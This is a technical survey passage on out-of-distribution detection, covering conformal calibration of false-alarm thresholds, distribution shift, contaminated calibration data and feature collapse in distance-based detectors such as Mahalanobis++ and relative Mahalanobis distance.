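Several recent detectors include a calibration step. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot that plans with a learned model of its surroundings and must detect when the model predicts something unlike its training data. The threshold on the model's uncertainty comes from held-out recordings. Successive moments in a recording are not exchangeable, so calibration uses each whole recording as one example. A threshold that is too low makes the robot needlessly cautious, and the resulting guarantee limits how often this happens in familiar situations.

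Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a generative model that turns each normal image into what should look like Gaussian noise. Their detector computes two statistics. One measures whether the individual noise values follow a Gaussian distribution, and the other whether they are independent. The detector converts each statistic to its rank among calibration images and uses the larger rank as the score. Taking the larger of two ranks makes high values more common, so a threshold of 0.95 would give more than 5% false alarms. They therefore use half of the calibration set to compute the ranks and the other half to set the threshold.

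They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + 4√(log(4/δ)/n) + √(log(2/δ)/n).

Bomatter and colleagues set aside 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With δ = 10% and a 5% target, the bound on the false-alarm rate is about 18%, which is much looser than necessary. The first half of the images fixes the ranks and therefore the score, so the Beta distribution applies to the 2,500 images in the second half. Under that distribution, ignoring ties, the realised rate is below about 5.6% with 90% probability. The rates they measured on test images were close to the targets.

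### The same false-alarm rate with very different misses

None of these guarantees limits the miss rate, for the reasons given in the previous section. Magesh et al. and Bomatter et al. both acknowledge this for their own detectors.

A threshold's false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many out-of-distribution inputs it misses. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the detector of Bomatter and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.946 against images of house numbers but only 0.671 against photographs of celebrities' faces. If the ROC curve for the faces is concave, a threshold with 5% false alarms misses at least 61% of them.

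Reehorst and Schniter report even larger differences. They used CIFAR-10 as normal data and compared detectors at thresholds that gave 5% false alarms on the test images. Their best combination of scores caught 99.3% of house numbers but only 54.3% of images from CIFAR-100. A Mahalanobis detector based on an ordinary classifier caught 4.3% of images from ImageNet, slightly fewer than the 5% expected from random flagging.

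## When normal data change or differ between groups

The false-alarm guarantee for a calibrated threshold holds only while new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. That distribution can change when the seasons change or a hospital buys a new scanner. The builder still wants the detector to accept the new inputs, but the detector may flag many of them.

### How far the rate can drift

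Let h be the total variation distance between the distribution of normal inputs used for calibration and the distribution of normal inputs in deployment. If the threshold was calibrated for a false-alarm rate of a, the false-alarm rate in deployment is at most a + h. This is because, by the definition of total variation, the probability of a flag at any fixed threshold differs between the two distributions by at most h. Averaging over calibration sets then gives the bound.

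Suppose a detector screens photographs from an outdoor camera. The scores of normal photographs follow a bell curve with mean 10 by day and another with mean 13 at night, both with a standard deviation of 2. If 10% of the calibration photographs were taken at night, the threshold for 5% false alarms is about 14.0. In winter, half of the photographs are taken at night, and the same threshold gives 16% false alarms.

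If day and night photographs never look alike, h is 0.4 and the bound is 45%. The proof also works with the distance between the two distributions of scores, which is only 0.22 here, so the bound falls to 27%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) stresses that for prediction intervals, too, changes that don't affect the score don't weaken the guarantee.

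A builder who knows an upper limit on h can calibrate for a rate of a − h instead of a. With 999 calibration inputs, a 5% target and h = 3%, the threshold becomes the 20th largest score instead of the 50th. If h is 5% or more, no finite threshold guarantees the 5% rate. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends this correction to shifts in which most scores move slightly and a small share change arbitrarily. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the extended correction to robot planning. It raises the quantile to account for the arbitrary changes, then adds the maximum size of the slight movements to the threshold.

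The difficulty is knowing h before the change happens. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) protects against every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, but requires an estimate of how much future shift to expect.

### Weighting the calibration data

If the builder knows how the normal data have changed, they can use a less cautious correction. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration inputs that have become more common. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A distance score doesn't use labels, so only the change in the inputs matters.

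1. For each calibration input, compute the weight w, which is the density of normal inputs in deployment divided by their density in the calibration data.
2. Compute the same weight for the new input.
3. Add the new input's weight to the weights of all calibration inputs that score at least as high as it does.
4. Divide by the total weight of the calibration inputs and the new input. Flag the new input if the result is at most a.

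Equal weights give the ordinary conformal p-value. If the weights are correct, the false-alarm rate in deployment is again at most a, averaged over calibration sets.

In the camera example, a day photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a night photograph gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold rises from 14.0 to 15.6, which brings the winter false-alarm rate back to 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the threshold falls if easy inputs become more common.

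Weighting makes the threshold less precise because fewer inputs carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). For 900 day and 100 night photographs, this is about 360 instead of 1,000. Some theoretical bounds depend only on the largest weight and can be far more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Such bounds treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller, while the rule of thumb reduces its effective size by roughly a sixth.

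### Where the weights come from

Computing the weights in the camera example requires only the shares of day and night photographs. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case in which one hospital tells another what fraction of its patients belong to a certain group. If patients within each group are alike at both hospitals, the weight for a group is the ratio of its fractions at the two hospitals.

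If the weights are unknown, the builder can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of coming from deployment, the input's weight is q/(1 − q), up to a constant that cancels. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise with five features, using prediction intervals that should miss the true value 10% of the time. After an artificial shift, the intervals missed it 17.8% of the time without weights, 9.2% with the true weights and 9.0% with estimated weights.

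Estimating the ratio for images is much harder than for five features. The method also needs calibration data wherever normal inputs can occur in deployment, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states. If the calibration set never includes normal night photographs, no finite weight can represent them.

In OOD detection, unlike in the aerofoil test, the unlabelled deployment inputs may include OOD ones. If these are common in deployment and absent from the calibration set, the classifier gives them very large weights. An input whose weight exceeds a fraction a of the total weight can never be flagged, however high its score. With 1,000 calibration inputs of average weight 1 and a 5% target, this happens at a weight of about 53. A builder who estimates weights from raw deployment data may therefore end up with a detector that accepts the inputs it should flag. The correct ratio compares normal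 inputs only, so computing it requires knowing which deployed inputs are normal.

### Relying on recent data

Barber and colleagues use the same procedure but fix the weights in advance, which avoids density ratios. A builder who expects gradual change can give the new input a weight of 1, the latest calibration input 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on.

For independent inputs, the false-alarm rate is at most

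a + 2 × (h₁w₁ + … + hₙwₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where hᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration input i and the new input. With equal weights and equal distances, this is about a + 2h, which is looser than the direct argument above because the theorem covers more general cases. If nothing has changed, every hᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds exactly.

The builder can use the method without knowing the hᵢ, which are needed only to calculate the guarantee. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each input and the weights are based on 0.99, the false-alarm rate rises by at most 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the bound on the false-alarm rate is higher by 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of calibration inputs that have arrived since the change. That is 37 percentage points after 100 inputs and 5 after 300.

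Faster forgetting shortens this period but leaves less data. The weights above add up to at most 100, including the new input's own weight of 1, so the p-value can't be lower than 1%. A threshold for 0.1% false alarms is therefore impossible, however much older data is available.

In simulations with two sudden changes, prediction intervals designed to miss the true value 10% of the time missed it 16.5% of the time without weights and 11.6% with them. On Australian electricity data, the figures were 14.8% and 11.0%. In those tests the true value became available after each prediction, but an OOD detector does not automatically receive labels showing which recent inputs were normal.

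### Calibration sets that contain outliers

If nobody checks recent inputs before adding them to the calibration set, some will be OOD. These usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold. The detector then gives fewer false alarms but misses more OOD inputs.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a bound for a calibration set with n₀ normal inputs and n₁ unnoticed outliers:

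false-alarm rate ≤ a − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − a − F),

where F is the average share of those outliers that score no higher than the threshold. If F is below 1 − a, the rate stays below its target.

For example, suppose 999 calibration inputs include 29 outliers, which have the highest scores. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is the 50th largest score, which is only the 21st largest normal score. The actual false-alarm rate is therefore 21/971, or about 2.2%. If the outliers had the lowest scores instead, the rate would be 50/971, or about 5.15%. A small amount of contamination therefore increases false alarms only slightly, even in the worst case, but it can greatly increase misses.

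Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove outliers also removes some normal inputs, which makes the threshold too low. In Label-Trim, a method from Bashari and colleagues, a person checks the m highest-scoring calibration inputs and deletes only the confirmed outliers. They tested it with CIFAR-10 as normal data and a score based on the classifier's outputs, not on distance. The table shows their results for images of house numbers as outliers, with 3,000 calibration images, 3% contamination and a target of 1% false alarms.

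| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarms | House numbers caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 19% |
| Delete all outliers, using perfect knowledge | 1.0% | 32% |
| Delete the top 3% of scores unchecked | 2.5% | 51% |
| Check the top 50 scores and delete the outliers | 0.9% | 31% |
| Check 50 random images and keep only the normal ones | 0% | 0% |

Checking 50 well-chosen images recovers nearly all of the lost detections. Checking 50 random images leaves at most 50 images, too few for the detector to flag anything at a 1% false-alarm rate. Deleting images without checking them catches the most house numbers, but only because it exceeds the permitted false-alarm rate.

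The theorem for Label-Trim holds for at most a × (n + 1) checks, where n is the size of the calibration set. The limit in this experiment is 30, so the theorem does not cover the 50 checks Bashari and colleagues made. It would cover them at a 2% target, where the measured false-alarm rate, averaged over six OOD datasets, was 1.7%. Label-Trim's advantage shrinks as contamination grows, because 50 checks then find a smaller share of the outliers. With 5% contamination, Label-Trim caught about 26% of house numbers, compared with 30% with perfect knowledge.

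### Updating the threshold with human labels

A system can adjust its threshold during deployment using labels from people who review flagged inputs. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, prove a guarantee for such a system that limits misses, which they call "false positives". The guarantee does not limit false alarms. It doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the labels supply information about the OOD distribution.

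With scores reversed so that larger means more unusual, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with a threshold so low that the detector flags everything, and send every input to an expert.
2. Once there is a higher threshold, send the expert every flagged input and a random 20% of accepted ones.
3. Use the inputs that the expert labels OOD to estimate the miss rate at every possible threshold. An OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, to make up for the 80% that nobody checked.
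4. Add a safety margin to each estimate, and choose the highest threshold at which the total is at most 5%.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as new inputs arrive.

The margin must hold at all thresholds and all times simultaneously, because the algorithm repeatedly uses the data to revise which inputs to label. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of labelled OOD inputs. After a short initial period in which the expert sees every input, the miss rate stays below 5% with a chosen probability, provided that inputs are independent and their distributions don't change.

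The number of inputs the expert must label depends mainly on how rare OOD inputs are. In simulations, the expert had to label every input until a usable threshold existed, which took 1,770 inputs when 20% were OOD and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both figures correspond to about 354 OOD inputs, so if one input in a thousand were OOD, the expert would have to label about 354,000 inputs before a usable threshold existed.

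Labelling continues after that. Because the simulated scores overlap, the best threshold that misses 5% of OOD inputs also flags about 11% of normal inputs. The expert would then still see about 42% of all inputs when 20% are OOD, and about 30% when 2.5% are. In the second case, more than half of the labels come from the random checks.

These experiments used a smaller margin than the theorem requires, with constants chosen by simulating coin tosses. With the proved margin, 1,000 candidate thresholds and the same 80% confidence, finding the first usable threshold would take about 17,000 labelled OOD inputs instead of 354. Measured miss rates stayed below 5% in the tests without distribution change, but the theorem doesn't explain why so few labels were enough.

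Vishwakarma and colleagues also changed the OOD data partway through. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and the nearest-neighbour score, they replaced digits, house numbers and textures with images from three datasets that included CIFAR-100. The miss rate rose above 5% and stayed there until enough new labels arrived. Using only recent OOD labels shortened this period but widened the margin, which kept the threshold further from the best one. A more cautious version discards the old labels when it detects a change and sends everything to the expert again. *ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback to adapt the score as well as the threshold.

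If only the normal data change, the limit on misses still holds, but false alarms can increase. In one simulation, normal scores moved an eighth of a standard deviation closer to OOD scores. This shift raises the calculated false-alarm rate at the best threshold with 5% misses from about 16% to 20%. The algorithm does not prevent this because it uses only the OOD labels to set the threshold.

### A low average can hide a high rate

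A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can have a much higher rate for some kinds of normal input, even when nothing changes after calibration. If a group makes up 5% of normal inputs, the detector could flag every member of that group and still have an overall rate of 5%, if it flagged no other normal inputs.

| Share of night photographs | Threshold for 5% overall | False alarms by day | False alarms at night |
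|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.6 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 14.0 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 2% | 13.4 | 4.3% | 41% |

The rarer the night photographs, the less they influence the threshold and the more often the detector flags them. Weighting for covariate shift doesn't solve this, because it only corrects the average for the new mixture. The classes of a neural classifier can differ in the same way. Müller and Hein found that some spread much more widely than others in feature space.

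Calibrating each group separately solves this problem, a method Barber and colleagues mention as Mondrian conformal prediction. In the example, the thresholds become 13.3 by day and 16.3 at night, and each group has 5% false alarms. The detector now catches more OOD inputs by day but misses those at night that score between 14.0 and 16.3. Each group's guarantee still holds if the proportions of the groups change, as long as the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same.

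Every group needs its own calibration data. For a 5% rate, that means at least 19 inputs from each group, or 45 for 90% confidence. If a group makes up 2% of normal inputs, a random sample needs about 2,250 inputs to include 45 from that group on average.

When there are many small groups, some are also likely to have false-alarm rates well above the intended rate by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 classes with 50 calibration images each, and the threshold for each class is its second largest calibration score. The average false-alarm rate is 3.9%, but each class has a 3.4% chance of a rate above 10%. About 34 classes would therefore have more than twice the intended rate of 5%.

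The detector must also know which group an input belongs to. The time of day is easy to record, but a photograph's true class is unknown. Using the predicted class gives a guarantee for each predicted class, which may not protect a rare class that the classifier often mistakes for a common one. A safer rule computes a p-value against each class and flags the input only if all of them are at most 5%. This rule flags a normal input only if the p-value for its true class is at most 5%, so the guarantee holds for every true class. However, it misses more OOD inputs, because it flags only those that look unusual for every class.

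Dividing the data into ever smaller groups cannot produce a useful guarantee for each individual input. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that prediction intervals with such a guarantee would have infinite expected length. Suppose a detector had to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% for every possible normal input, whatever the normal distribution. Any input could be a normal one so rare that the calibration set almost never contains it, so the detector could not flag any input with more than about 5% probability. It would therefore miss about 95% or more of OOD inputs.

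## How the network's features limit what distance can show

A calibrated threshold controls false alarms for any feature map, including one that maps novel inputs to the same points as normal ones. No threshold can then separate the two. Researchers call this feature collapse, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) credits the idea to van Amersfoort and colleagues, who built the DUQ detector in 2020.

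Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Normal inputs come from two classes, one with x₁ near −1 and the other with x₁ near 1. In both classes, x₂ is near 0, and both numbers have a standard deviation of 0.1. Because x₁ alone separates the classes, a classifier's feature map may output x₁ and drop x₂. A novel input at (1, 5) is 50 standard deviations from the normal data, but its feature is 1, the mean of the second class. Its Mahalanobis score is therefore zero, and a detector with any positive threshold accepts it.

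If all OOD inputs have x₂ near 5 and the same x₁ values as normal inputs, the total variation distance between normal and OOD inputs is practically 1, but the distance between their features is 0. Any detector that uses only these features and has a 5% false alarm rate therefore misses 95% of OOD inputs.

Classification accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a network that kept both numbers would classify normal inputs equally well. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) makes this point with two networks trained on a toy dataset of interlocking half-moons. Held-out normal data don't reveal it either, since x₂ is near 0 in all of those inputs.

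A network may also shrink a direction without dropping it. Suppose the feature map outputs x₁ and 0.01 × x₂, so the novel input lands at (1, 0.05). Its Euclidean distance from the class mean is 0.05, smaller than that of many normal inputs. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the shrinking because it accounts for how much each feature varies on normal data. The second feature has a standard deviation of 0.001, so the input is 50 standard deviations from the mean. Its squared distance is 50² = 2,500, far above the 5% threshold of 5.99.

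Builders often add a small constant λ to every variance so that directions with almost no variance don't dominate the score. With λ = 0.001, the novel input's score falls from 2,500 to 2.5 and the 5% threshold is about 3.5, so the detector accepts the input.

### Training on a single domain

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this kind of collapse is normal when all the training classes share one visual context, as microscope images of colon tissue do. The features that distinguish tissue images from other pictures are the same in every class, so representing them doesn't help the network tell the classes apart, and the usual penalty on large weights favors leaving them out. For a simple linear network, they show that the best feature map ignores every direction except the one that separates the classes, as in the example above.

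They trained a ResNet-50, an image classifier with 2,048 features, on eight such datasets. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry the variance of the features, was 5.2 for six classes of colon tissue. It was close to the number of classes on six of the datasets. For five classes of rock photographs, it was 308, because rocks of the same type look very different.

The theorem concerns the nearest-neighbour score. It divides the feature space into a class subspace, which contains the few directions with the most variance, and the subspace at right angles to it.

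- The part of a normal feature vector outside the class subspace has an average squared length of at most τ².
- Normal and OOD inputs differ mainly in directions where normal features hardly vary. Inside the class subspace, they differ by only a small amount ε.
- OOD feature vectors also have little length outside the class subspace. The theorem doesn't list this condition, but the proof uses it.

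The Wasserstein distance between the normal and OOD scores is therefore at most ε + 4τ². That distance is the average amount one would have to move the scores of one group to reproduce the distribution of the other. The nearest-neighbour score uses straight-line distance, which comes almost entirely from the class subspace, where OOD inputs look normal.

The term 4τ² is wrong as stated, because it comes from a lemma about squared distances and the score is an unsquared distance. Suppose every normal feature vector lies on its class mean, and every OOD vector lies 0.1 from a class mean, at right angles to the class subspace. The theorem's conditions then hold with ε = 0 and τ = 0.1. The scores are 0 for normal inputs and 0.1 for OOD inputs, but the theorem allows a difference of at most 0.04. The first step of the proof gives an error of order τ instead of τ², which is consistent with this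 example.

The example also shows that similar scores need not lead to misses, since any threshold between 0 and 0.1 separates the two groups perfectly. Detection depends on how far apart the scores are relative to the variation among normal scores, and the theorem does not bound this. Yang and colleagues do not claim that their bounds are tight and offer them as a diagnostic tool.

For the Mahalanobis score, they argue that λ limits how much the suppressed directions can contribute. The contribution is at most the squared length outside the class subspace divided by λ, which is 0.05²/0.001 = 2.5 in the example above, so the argument depends on λ being large enough. In their experiments, OOD inputs had more length outside the class subspace than normal inputs did in 38 of 40 trained networks, though the signal was weak. On OOD images from other domains, the Mahalanobis score did better than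 the seven other scores they tried.

Their remedy uses DINOv2, a network already trained on many kinds of images, as a teacher. They take the teacher's features, remove the directions that separate the training classes, and train the new network to predict what remains while it also learns to classify. They discard the teacher after training. The table shows the false-alarm rate of the Mahalanobis score at a threshold that detects 95% of OOD images, averaged over the eight datasets.

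| Features | OOD images from other domains | Unseen classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained with the teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| The teacher's own features | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The teacher supplies information that the training set lacks about how images from different domains differ. It provides little information about differences within a domain. With the teacher's features, a threshold that caught 95% of unseen colon tissue types also flagged every normal image. In a network that started as a copy of the teacher, the remedy reduced false alarms on other domains only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

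### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

A distance threshold can also miss a novel input because its feature vector is short. Suppose the feature vector of an OOD input has a component of 4 standard deviations in a direction where all class means are zero, which adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the whole vector were half as long, that component would add only 4, even though the vector would still point in the same unusual direction.

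Müller and Hein found this pattern in SwinV2-B, the classifier whose feature lengths varied far more than a Gaussian model predicts. Inputs with short feature vectors got low distance scores whether or not they were in-distribution. When Müller and Hein lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images, the detector caught more of them, and when they shortened the vectors, it caught fewer. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept an entirely black image, since images with little variation produce weak activations and hence short feature vectors.

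Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length,

z → z / ‖z‖,

and then estimates the class means and the shared covariance from the rescaled vectors. It requires no retraining. At thresholds that accept 95% of normal images, it cut the share of NINCO images that SwinV2-B missed from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, the average share missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%.

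The method made three of the 44 classifiers worse. Two of them were vision transformers trained with the augreg recipe, whose feature lengths already roughly matched the Gaussian model. For the larger transformer, the share of OOD images missed rose from 21.0% to 23.9%.

Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic images such as noise, counting a test as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of the images. SwinV2-B failed ten tests with the ordinary Mahalanobis score and none after normalisation. Normalisation also spread false alarms more evenly across classes, with the wrongly flagged images coming from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634.

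Normalisation deliberately collapses feature vectors that differ only in length, such as (1, 1) and (10, 10), to the same point. A detector can then no longer catch an OOD input whose features differ from normal ones only in length. Some earlier detectors use length as their score, on the assumption that OOD inputs have shorter feature vectors. Müller and Hein report that this doesn't hold for classifiers in general. Their results suggest that length usually hurts the Mahalanobis score more than it helps, but a builder has to check this for each network.

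### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Distance can also miss OOD inputs that differ from normal ones in only a few features. With 512 features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input has a standard deviation of 32. If an OOD input lies 6 standard deviations from the nearest class in a single direction, that adds only 36 to its squared distance, which random variation in the other 511 directions can easily hide.

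*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD data. The OOD images had clearly larger distances than in-distribution images in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, the distances were similar on average, but those directions still made up much of the score.

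Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance:

relative distance to class k = d²ₖ(z) − d²₀(z).

Here d²ₖ is the usual squared distance to the mean of class k, and d²₀ is the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without class labels. The score is the smallest relative distance over all classes. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians are nearly identical, so their contributions to the two distances cancel. In directions that separate the classes, the contributions don't cancel, because the single Gaussian has a much larger variance.

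Subtracting the single Gaussian's distance also implicitly treats that Gaussian as the OOD distribution. Up to a constant, half the relative distance is the logarithm of the single Gaussian's density divided by the class density. The best possible detector uses the same kind of ratio, but with the true OOD density in the numerator. The relative distance therefore works well to the extent that OOD inputs resemble samples from the single Gaussian fitted to all the normal data, which is plausible for near-OOD inputs. The relative distance doesn't follow a chi-squared distribution, so its threshold has to come from calibration data.

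The table shows some of the AUROCs that Ren and colleagues report. CLINC is a dataset of requests to a chatbot.

| Network | Normal data | OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Trained from scratch | DNA sequences | other DNA sequences | 0.531 | 0.690 |
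| BERT, not fine-tuned | CLINC | out-of-scope requests | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | out-of-scope requests | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |

The improvement disappeared or reversed for some large pre-trained networks after fine-tuning on the normal data. Ren and colleagues suspect that most of the features then distinguish normal from OOD inputs, leaving little noise to cancel.

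They also followed the network for DNA sequences during training. Between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score fell from 0.662 to 0.531, although accuracy on test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with accuracy and then levelled off. The most accurate version of a network may therefore be one of the worst for distance-based detection.

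Cancelling the low-variance directions can also remove useful information. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that those directions were the best ones for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Müller and Hein's results for one network, ConvNeXtV2-B, are consistent with this. The relative distance missed fewer NINCO images than the ordinary distance (28.1% against 30.3%) but more images of textures (33.2% against 30.4%), which are far-OOD. With SwinV2-B, the relative distance missed fewer of both. When Müller and Hein normalised the features first, the ordinary distance missed an average of 34.9% of OOD images across the 44 classifiers, against 38.9% for the relative distance.

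### Whether compact classes help

Long training tends to pull the features of each class together until they nearly coincide, with the class means equally far apart. This is called neural collapse, and it concerns normal inputs, whereas feature collapse concerns where the network maps novel inputs. Tighter classes alone don't determine whether detection improves, because that also depends on what happens to the OOD features. If the spread within each class halves and the OOD features stay where they are, their squared Mahalanobis distances increase fourfold and detection becomes easier. If the deviations of the OOD features also halve, the distances stay the same.

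*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that making each class's features more compact worsens OOD detection. It compares a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with and without CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between each feature vector and its class centre. The average AUROC on three OOD datasets was 0.9366 with the penalty and 0.9483 without it.

This is weak evidence, because the comparison used a single run of each version. Ray repeated only the CenterLoss version, and its average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085 over five runs, with a best result of 0.9448. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, as large as the reported effect. The score also combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures, using a small network that Ray trained partly on house numbers, one of the three kinds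 of OOD input in the test.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use compactness as a source of information. A normal input is close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. An OOD input tends to be fairly far from every class, so its distances vary less. With the sign reversed so that larger means more unusual, their score is

smallest squared distance − α × variance of the squared distances over all classes,

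computed on normalised features.

If C class means are all K apart and a normal input's feature vector lies exactly on its own class mean, its squared distance is 0 to that mean and K² to each of the other C − 1. The variance of these C squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C². Kim and Yoon prove that the variance for normal inputs stays close to this value if their feature vectors lie close to their class means. They also prove that it is then larger than the variance for any OOD input whose feature vector is nearly at right angles to every class mean.

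The second result covers few cases when there are many classes. With 1,000 perfectly compact classes and class means of length 1, it applies only if the cosine of the angle to every class mean is below 0.032 in absolute value. Even a random direction in 2,048 dimensions will almost certainly exceed this for some class.

A more informative formula in their proof gives the variance as 4R²ρ/(C − 1) for straight-line distance and feature vectors of length 1. Here R is the length of the class means, and ρ is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the class subspace. The variance is therefore lower when more of the vector's length lies outside that subspace, a signal that Yang and colleagues found to be weak in single-domain networks. If an OOD input's features lie entirely inside the subspace, its variance is as high as that of an ideal normal input. In Kim and Yoon's tests, normal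 inputs had a larger average ρ than OOD inputs in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes.

The gains over Mahalanobis++ were small but consistent. Average AUROC rose from 0.878 to 0.886 on ImageNet, from 0.828 to 0.838 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.908 to 0.911 on CIFAR-10. The variance alone reached only 0.599 on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon chose α using example OOD images, so the method needs some OOD data as well as normal data. It helped least with a network that had 768 features for 1,000 classes, which is too few dimensions for all the class means to be equally far apart.

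Other results are also mixed. When Yang and colleagues used supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together, the false-alarm rate of the Mahalanobis score on other domains rose from 25.6% to 32.0%. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes its central finding, that detectors fail on simple geometric structures, to neural collapse. Harun and colleagues, by contrast, controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse helped detection.

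Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They measured neural collapse in many classifiers and found that scores based on class means or decision boundaries did better when features were more collapsed, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the data did better when features were less collapsed. Whether compactness helps or hurts detection therefore probably depends on the score.

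### Training that preserves distances

A more direct way to prevent feature collapse is to require that the feature map h roughly preserve distances. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, state the requirement as a two-sided bound, known as a bi-Lipschitz condition:

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′).

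Here d is a distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping the features of distant inputs apart. The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. An upper bound alone would not prevent collapse, since a network that gives every input the same features satisfies it.

SNGP applies to networks made of residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalisation limits the size of the layer's weights so that g stretches distances by at most a factor c. If c is below 1, the triangle inequality shows that the layer multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. SNGP also replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows as an input's features move away from those of the training data. DUQ measures the distance to class centres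 and uses a training penalty to encourage a two-sided bound on how much distances change, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that the bound holds for new inputs.

The lower bound gives the gap that the nearest-neighbour guarantee requires. If an OOD input is at least D from every normal input, its features are at least L₁ × D from all normal features. A threshold just below L₁ × D therefore catches every such input. A normal input within r of some training input has a score of at most L₂ × r, so it causes no false alarm if D/r is greater than L₂/L₁.

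This ratio grows quickly with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, L₁ is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and L₂ is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, so OOD inputs would have to be about 59,000 times as far from the normal data as normal inputs are from their nearest training input. With c = 0.1 the factor is only 7.4, but each layer can then change its input very little.

Detection depends on the ratio of the two Lipschitz bounds. Dividing all features by ten makes the Lipschitz constant ten times smaller without changing which inputs are nearest to each other. A small constant therefore doesn't by itself increase collapse, although *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* and *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argue that it does so by concentrating the features around their mean.

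The condition also doesn't specify which distance between inputs to preserve. If d is the distance between pixel values, a nearest-neighbour detector that works directly on pixels needs only D > r, so the bound guarantees less for the network's features than for the raw image. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to novelty, because shifting a photograph slightly can change many pixels, while a near-OOD photograph may differ little from a normal one. Liu and colleagues call for a distance that reflects meaning and argue that the two-sided bound usually leads a trained network to preserve one, but this doesn't follow from the inequality. In their experiments on images and chatbot requests, SNGP was competitive with an ensemble of networks at detecting OOD inputs.

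For most image classifiers, the lower bound can't hold for all inputs. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and any continuous map to 512 features must give some different images the same features. The bound could hold on a smaller set that contains the normal images, but OOD images may lie outside that set. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about networks that reduce an image's resolution from layer to layer. Under fairly mild conditions, their residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs, so two images that differ only in fine detail can still have the same features.

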